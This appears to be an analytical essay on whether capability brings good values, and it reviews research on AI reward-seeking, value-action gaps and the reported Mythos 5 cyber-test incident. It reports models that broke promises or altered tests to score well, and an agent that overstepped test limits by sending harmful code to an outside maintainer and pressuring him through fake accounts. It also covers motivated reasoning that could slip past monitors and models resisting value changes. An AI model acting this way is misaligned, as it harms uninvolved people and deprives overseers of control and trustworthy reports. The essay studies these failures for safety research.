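| | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | 40% | 24% |
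| Late checkpoint | 87% | 9% |

Believing that the grader rewards finishing the task roughly doubled the odds that the early checkpoint would break its promise, and multiplied the late checkpoint's odds by almost 70. An examiner who told the models that honesty would score well would have found the late checkpoint more honest than the early one, and might have concluded that training had improved its character.

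In one transcript, which Højmark and colleagues picked as a vivid example, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership regards any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that keeping its commitment would make the automatic tests fail, so it broke the commitment. It worked out which of the two standards would determine its score, but in the published extract it never considered whether the score was worth having. This is what one would expect of a competent planner if the no-reflection claim is correct.

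However, the transcript doesn't show the model's final goal. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it seeks approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding further changes to itself, and their method can't distinguish the two.

Their results therefore mainly concern likelihood, and suggest that training for ability alone can make a model give less weight to what its developers want, relative to what earns a high score. The evidence for the trend comes from a single run, mostly on short tasks, and the documents may have changed the models in unintended ways. Two other models provide further support. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had trained them on coding tasks in which they learned to cheat by altering the tests. In one coding evaluation, learning to cheat raised the average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points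 in gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already sometimes does, which raises the question of which habits become dominant. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training. *Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to study when training favours reward-seeking, in which a model thinks about reward, over habits that earn reward without that thinking. It suggests that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, and in the toy model even very rare reward-seeking can take over if the training is varied enough.

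To see why, suppose each kind of task has its own shortcut, which works nowhere else, while thinking about the grader works on every task. At first, the model's tendency to use the right shortcut is a hundred times as strong as its tendency to think about the grader. Each round of training on a task doubles the strength of every tendency that works on that task. The developers can run at most ten rounds.

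| | Readiness to use a task's own shortcut | Readiness to think about the grader |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1 | 0.01 |
| Ten rounds on one kind of task | 1,024 | 10.24 |
| One round on each of ten kinds | 2 | 10.24 |

When a model trains on one kind of task, the shortcut stays a hundred times stronger than thinking about the grader. When it trains on ten kinds, it practices each shortcut for only one round but practices thinking about the grader in all ten, which ends up five times stronger than any single shortcut.

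The same arithmetic would favour any other habit that is rewarded in every environment. Honestly trying to do what the developers intended would gain just as much, as long as graders always rewarded it. Reward-seeking has the advantage only where a grader can be fooled or rewards the wrong thing. A million environments are bound to include some like that, but developers can change how many there are and how much they matter.

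The traits that a model brings to reinforcement learning also affect the outcome. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which traits with a head start tend to pull further ahead. If the model in the example had begun with a strong habit of honest effort, ten varied rounds would have made that habit dominant instead. All of these models describe which goals training tends to produce, and none of them implies that a capable agent must have one goal or can't have another.

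### Values from human text

Francis Heylighen argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that language models absorb human values along with human knowledge, so the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to them. People who publish plans usually want to help someone, start a business or reduce a cost, and they usually condemn murder when they mention it. A model that has learned to continue such text will tend to continue it decently. Asked to design a system that makes as many paperclips as possible, it will suggest wire, machinery and perhaps new materials. Heylighen says it will never propose using human flesh, because nothing in its training text makes that a plausible next step.

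Heylighen also argues, more ambitiously, that no intelligence could cope with the world if its values were separate from its knowledge. He bases this on the frame problem, which Müller and Cannon also discussed. With about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, a game of chess can go in about 30^60, or 4 × 10^88, ways, which is more than the number of particles in the universe. A 500-word answer from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could take 10^2000 forms. No computer could evaluate them all, so any mind has to ignore almost everything. He says values make this possible by picking out what is relevant, and an agent that judged everything by one rigid goal would be overwhelmed.

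If that were right, it would count against the possibility of a brilliant paperclip maximizer, not just its likelihood. But AlphaZero faces the same 4 × 10^88 games as in his example, and it plays better than any human with winning as its only goal. By playing against itself, it learned which positions tend to lead to a win, so it can ignore the rest. Heylighen is right that it needs a way to judge what is relevant, but it got this from its goal and from experience, not from a broad set of humane values.

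Heylighen can answer that chess is a closed world with fixed rules, whereas a paperclip maximizer would have to deal with people, weather and burrowing rodents. It would need far more knowledge to see what mattered, but it could have that knowledge without caring about the people it dealt with. A burglar in a strange house, for example, can tell at a glance which drawers to open and which floorboard might wake the owner, without caring about the owner's welfare.

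The modest version of the argument is much better. Bostrom reasonably guessed that simple goals would be easier to build than human-like values, at a time when people expected to write a machine's goal by hand. But capable models pretrained on human text learn early on to at least imitate human values, which makes some disastrous goals less likely than they would be in a machine without that pretraining.

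How much of this inheritance survives later training is uncertain. Lambert says that reinforcement learning now generally uses more computing than pretraining. The developers of the model Beam, for instance, pretrained it on 6,144 chips for less than four weeks, then ran reinforcement learning on about 10,500 chips for four weeks, which is at least 1.7 times as much chip time. Heylighen expects reinforcement learning to bring models closer to people's values because the reward comes from people's approval. In much of the newer training, though, the reward comes from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. The o3 checkpoints had also learned from human text, but the late one still broke its promise when it predicted that this would score well.

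Heylighen is also optimistic because he thinks language models have no final goals of their own, since they don't have to keep themselves alive and evolution has given them no drive to do so. In his view, their goals come from their users. If he is right, today's models are poor evidence for or against the orthogonality thesis, which is about how intelligence combines with final goals. But training, like evolution, can produce lasting tendencies, and reward-seeking seems to be one. Whether or not we call it a goal, it can outweigh what users and developers want.

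### If moral scores rise with ability

Heylighen cites Tanmay and colleagues (2023) and Takemoto (2026) for the view that language models seem to get better at moral reasoning as they get better at reasoning in general. He adds that recent chatbots appear to have reached the highest levels of the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's scale of moral development, which runs from self-interest, through following convention, to reasoning from universal principles. The growing aversion to coercive power that Mazeika and colleagues found is consistent with this view.

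A model that gets better at law, history and logic would be expected to get better at discussing dilemmas too. Dung's amoralist, who writes excellent papers on ethics, would also score well on Kohlberg's scale, so a high score doesn't show that a model acts on its moral judgements. The companies that build the most capable models also spend heavily on teaching them good conduct, which may explain much of the trend. To isolate the effect of capability, researchers have to study training that leaves out this teaching, as the o3 run did. In that run, the late checkpoint was either more honest or much less honest than the early one, depending on what it thought would score well.

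Bostrom's thesis is about which combinations of ability and goals are possible, so even a strong correlation between ability and good conduct would not refute it. If 99 of the 100 most capable models were kind and one was cruel, the cruel one would show that great ability and cruelty can go together. Even 100 kind models would not show that a cruel one was impossible if every developer had been trying to make a kind one.

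The test Dung proposed is harder to pass but more informative. Researchers could try to train the decency out of a capable model while preserving everything else. If its ability to plan and solve problems collapsed whatever method they used, that would be a serious reason to think that intelligence depends on good values, as Railton suspects. In roughly the reverse experiment, Hu and colleagues deleted what small models had learned from cheating, and those models could still do their tasks.

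## Whether models act on their own moral judgements, 2024 to 2026

A model that answers moral questions well may still not act on its answers, just as an amoralist may write excellent papers on ethics. Researchers test this by asking a model what it values or what it thinks of an act, then comparing its answer with what it does when it has the choice. If models carry out long plans without considering whether they should, then planning doesn't require an agent to consider that question. If they do consider it, researchers can check whether doing so changes how the models then act.

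Most of this research concerns judgements about means, such as whether a model may deceive someone to finish a task, rather than whether the task is worth finishing. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about evaluative reflection. Still, if a model acts against its own judgement about a means, we have little reason to expect it to act on a judgement about its goal.

### Stated values and chosen actions

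Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025) built a large test of this kind in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*. They combined 56 values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's work, such as loyalty, wealth and obedience, with 11 social topics and 12 cultures. For each of the 7,392 combinations, they prepared one action that fits the value and one that goes against it. Language models rated their agreement with the value in that setting and, in a separate task, selected one of the two actions. The selected actions often failed to match the ratings, and the size of the mismatch varied considerably between models and settings.

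Some of these mismatches may be harmless. A model that endorses loyalty when asked about loyalty alone, but says it would report a friend's fraud rather than cover it up, may value loyalty but value honesty more. The test also compares two kinds of answer, since the model picks a description of an action instead of performing it. It can't show what a model would do when it has tools and a difficult task and nobody is asking about its values.

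### What Mythos 5 judged and what it did

A more realistic case arose by accident in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing how well AI models could break into a simulated computer network. AISI had given the models internet access and switched off some of their developers' safeguards. Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, failed to get in by the permitted means and turned to a software project whose developers were not involved in the test. It submitted harmful code and used fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no real-world harm. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the test's limits in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organizations.

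During the attack, Mythos 5 called its targets "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If it attacked only because it thought nobody real was involved, learning that real people were involved should have stopped it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested this for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026).

On a long task, a model periodically replaces its record of the work with a summary and continues from it. The researchers took the summary from the moment before Mythos 5 submitted the code. They removed misleading words such as "persona" and made up to 16 further edits that suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test. In some trials, they let the model continue its task for up to 50 turns, while another model simulated the internet's responses so that nothing reached the outside world. In other trials, they asked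 it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the test.

After about four edits, Mythos 5 more often than not answered that the attack would be harmful and out of bounds. Its behavior didn't change, and with all 16 edits it continued the attack in every trial. The researchers then added a section to the summary with an explicit instruction not to attack, and the model still attacked in 3 of 25 trials.

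Those three trials are alarming, but the other 22 are also informative. Facts about harm changed what Mythos 5 said but not what it did, whereas a plain prohibition usually stopped it. If the model had treated the harm as a strong reason to stop, it should hardly have needed the prohibition.

Järviniemi and colleagues found a similar gap in five of the six other models in their main comparison. These models often attacked in situations where they said attacking would harm a real person. The sixth, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, didn't attack. The result depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 still showed a clear gap. A question that mentions harm to real people may prompt some of the caution it is meant to measure.

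The questions and the attacks also took place in separate trials, as Tech Times UK points out in *AI Showed No Mercy, Continuing Its Cyberattack* (2026), so Mythos 5 did not say that the attack was harmful and then carry it out in the same trial. Philosophers call acting against one's own better judgement "akrasia", or weakness of will, and the usual example is someone who lights a cigarette while thinking that she shouldn't. Mythos 5 could produce the judgement when asked, but its reasoning while it was working often contained no such judgement.

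### Whether thinking about harm made a difference

The researchers could read each model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. In the runs where a model attacked, it mentioned possible harm to real people or systems 11 to 57 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Every model that attacked therefore did so many times without mentioning such harm. This is fairly direct evidence for the no-reflection claim, at least as a description of how these systems work. The models tried one approach after another, recovered from setbacks and adapted their plans, and nothing in this process required them to ask whether they should be attacking.

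These percentages leave out the runs in which thinking about harm may have stopped a model from attacking, so they don't show that such thinking is useless. Anthropic tested its effect by replaying the original run from different points without real internet access. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of replays from early points. When Anthropic edited the model's previous reasoning to include a remark that real people could get hurt, the figure fell to 13 per cent.

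From the middle of the attack onwards, Mythos 5 stopped on its own in 2 per cent of replays, and in only 5 per cent when the edited record showed it was dealing with real developers. Anthropic suggested that a kind of "momentum" kept it going.

A moral consideration can have a large effect on what a model does if it comes early enough. This fits AISI's results, because AISI made its edits after Mythos 5 had settled on the attack. But timing may not be the whole explanation, because AISI put its facts in a summary, while Anthropic's early edits put a concern about harm into the model's own reasoning. Anthropic's experiment shows the effect of adding that concern, but without those edits Mythos 5 usually went ahead.

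When Mythos 5 did consider whether its targets were real, it often reasoned badly. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 invalid arguments that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. In 90 per cent of its answers, Mythos 5 cited as evidence a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such files. In 12 per cent, it treated the date, 2026, as a sign that its environment was artificial. The researchers found no clearly invalid arguments for thinking the maintainer was real.

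One of the arguments had a moral premise. In 17 per cent of its answers, Mythos 5 reasoned that a responsible test would never authorize an attack on an outsider, so the maintainer had to be part of the test. This assumes that the test authorized the attack, which was the point in doubt. The premise is decent, but a more careful reasoner would have concluded from it that the attack was forbidden, rather than that nobody would be hurt, as Mythos 5 did.

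The researchers call this pattern "motivated reasoning", meaning that the model treats the evidence differently because it needs a particular conclusion in order to continue. Less capable Anthropic models made fewer such arguments, so a general lack of ability doesn't explain them. In a further experiment, the researchers asked Mythos 5 about the maintainer after every turn of 25 runs. The longer it worked on the task, the more often it answered that the maintainer was simulated, though the evidence gave it no reason to change its mind. Its judgement seems to have changed to fit its conduct. But AISI cautions, according to Tech Times UK, that the evidence doesn't establish whether the reasoning caused the attack or only justified what the model was already doing.

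This sort of reasoning also bears on Yudkowsky's strong form of the orthogonality thesis, which says that an agent with a strange goal needs no special defects. An agent that can carry on only by misreading the facts has a defect, and here it probably made Mythos 5 less effective. Mythos 5 pressed the developers until its budget ran out, but they had no connection with the network it was supposed to enter, so winning them over would probably not have helped. A planner that didn't care about them could have seen this and tried something else. Perhaps Mythos 5 needed an excuse because training had given it some aversion to harming people, which was strong enough to shape its reasoning but too weak to make it stop. If so, it misread the facts because of mixed motives, not a bad goal, and the case is no evidence that a single-minded agent would reason badly.

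### Why newer models attacked less

Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models in 100 invented scenarios. The scenarios gave the models a hacking exercise with a permitted target and a summary of failed attempts to reach that target. The researchers recorded how often each model tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider and, when it didn't, the main reason it gave in its chain of thought.

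| Model | Tried to deliver harmful code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |

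GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both have perfect records, but for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it met or expected practical difficulties, so a more capable model with the same outlook might have gone ahead. The researchers think this may partly explain why OpenAI's later models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, attacked more often than GPT-5.5.

Opus 5.5 and four other models mostly gave better reasons, but that category combines stopping because the target is out of bounds, which is following the rules of the task, with stopping because somebody would be hurt, which is a moral judgement. In the earlier trials, a prohibition worked where facts about harm did not, so it would be useful to know how many of these refusals mentioned harm.

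Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 behaved much better. Bot Mutiny reports that in Anthropic's own replays, newer models began the attack between 0 and 13 per cent of the time. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed to the improvement, while AISI says the newer models may have been careful because they realized they were being tested.

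Mythos 5 suggested in only 2 per cent of AISI's scenarios that its conduct might be under test, though it identified the purpose 45 per cent of the time when asked afterwards. The newer Anthropic models raised the possibility much more often. Their low scores could make them look better behaved than they are, because a model may behave worse when it doesn't suspect a test.

GPT-6 Astra's score of 32 per cent, by contrast, could make it look worse than it is. In 89 per cent of runs it stated that its tool results were fabricated. If it believed this, it may have attacked because it thought nobody could be hurt. The attacks still broke the rules of the exercise. In the original incident, Mythos 5 said much the same about real people, so a model's statement that its surroundings are fake is a poor excuse.

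The rates also depend heavily on the test. Mythos 5.1 attacked in about one run in 300 in AISI's scenarios, but according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, it took severely harmful actions in about 30 per cent of Anthropic's simulations, down from roughly 80 per cent for an earlier Mythos model. Before release, Anthropic had judged that Mythos 5 behaved roughly like Opus 4.8. But in AISI's scenarios, Mythos 5 attacked more than seven times as often, although Opus 4.8 ran out of working memory in 153 of its 200 runs and might otherwise have attacked more.

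### Training models to reason from written principles

If thinking about harm can cut the rate of attack from 83 to 13 per cent, developers have good reason to train models to think about it unprompted. Anthropic's researchers took an early step in 2022 with constitutional AI. A model criticizes and rewrites its own answers according to a written list of principles, and developers then train it on the revised answers.

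OpenAI's *Deliberative Alignment* (2024) applied the idea to models that reason before they answer. The developers show a model the relevant safety rules and have it reason about them while answering various requests. Another model, which also sees the rules, grades the results. The developers then remove the rules from the prompts of the best examples and train the model on those examples, so that it learns to recall the rules and reason from them without being shown them. Reinforcement learning then rewards answers that comply.

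Schoen and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, measured how well deliberative alignment reduces covert misconduct, such as hiding relevant information from a user or secretly breaking a rule. They trained two OpenAI models to reason from a short set of principles about openness. Across 26 tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent in o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent in o4-mini.

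This is good evidence that written reasoning can guide conduct, but the models also became more likely to say that they were being tested, and Schoen and colleagues found that this awareness itself reduced misconduct. The true effect of the principles is therefore probably smaller than the measured effect. The training also teaches only a limited kind of reflection, because the model has to work out what the principles require in a particular case but not whether they are good principles.

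In the long version of its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic invites Claude to evaluate its own values, which the paperclip counter had no occasion to do. Anthropic explains the reasons for most of what it asks, because it hopes Claude will examine the values described there and come to endorse them as its own. It also says it wants to know if Claude disagrees after careful thought.

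However, the constitution lists a few things that Claude must never do, even when it meets an argument for crossing the line that it can't immediately answer. It also asks Claude to give very high priority to not undermining human oversight of AI, above its broader ethical judgement. Anthropic's reason is that training is imperfect and might have given Claude bad values without anyone, including Claude, noticing. A model with bad values could reflect on them sincerely and still approve of them. Researchers have seen models reason towards keeping their current values when told that training would change them.

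Anthropic concedes that Claude's agreement with its constitution is weak evidence that the constitution is right, because the company trains Claude on it. A child brought up in a strict religion may likewise endorse it after much thought, and her endorsement is better evidence of how she was raised than of whether the religion is right. Her reflection can still affect what she does, since people often hold more firmly to values they have thought through. The constitution expresses the hope that this is true of Claude, but finding out requires looking at Claude's conduct. Six months after Anthropic published the constitution, Mythos 5 was writing to the maintainer under false names. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed that incident and some earlier ones to poor operational security and to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm for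 the sake of a narrow task.

The first of these faults is a particular problem for any method that relies on reflection. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training that rewards finished tasks may favour a model that reaches whatever conclusion allows it to finish, though they lack the information about Anthropic's training needed to confirm this. Such a model could reason from excellent principles and still act wrongly because it misjudged the facts in its own favour. It would also be harder to catch. In a similar incident, Anthropic's automated monitor would probably not have flagged the model's actions, because its reasoning made them look harmless.

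### Whose judgement it is

All these comparisons treat a model's answer as its judgement, but the answer may not be sincere. A model asked whether it would be wrong to harm a stranger might say yes whatever it was disposed to do, because its training text and its developers both favour that answer. Chains of thought are somewhat better evidence, since models write them while working, but nobody can yet verify that they describe what causes the model's behaviour. A model can also tell users something that differs from its reasoning. UK AISI found that Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, produced outputs misleading in this way significantly more often than Opus 4.6. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes models that cheat on very difficult tasks and typically don't mention it, even to a user who would obviously want to know.

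The model may also take on different roles when it judges and when it acts. A direct question about ethics puts it in the position of an adviser, while a half-finished hacking exercise puts it in the position of a contestant. A language model learns from text by both sorts of people and can continue either. On this view, Mythos 5 was less a hypocrite than a model playing two roles with a shared memory, only one of which had been asked for a moral opinion. Järviniemi and colleagues similarly suggest that the model's training in good conduct may carry over well to direct questions and poorly to long, difficult tasks. On either explanation, asking a model for its moral opinion is a poor way to predict what it will do several hours into a job.

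Whether these models have final goals is also disputed. Heylighen thinks that their goals come from their users, and the incident is consistent with this view, because AISI had told Mythos 5 to retrieve data from the simulated network. The researchers think that its reasoning was probably biased towards completing the task, but they say this is hard to analyse. Completing the task may have been a final goal, or the model may have been seeking a reward, as the late o3 checkpoint apparently did, or it may have had no goal beyond continuing what it had started. If models have no final goals, they can't examine them, and their failure to do so isn't evidence about agents that could. Either way, Mythos 5 pursued an objective through many obstacles without settling whether it ought to, and Anthropic could usually prevent the attack by making the model consider the harm before it began.
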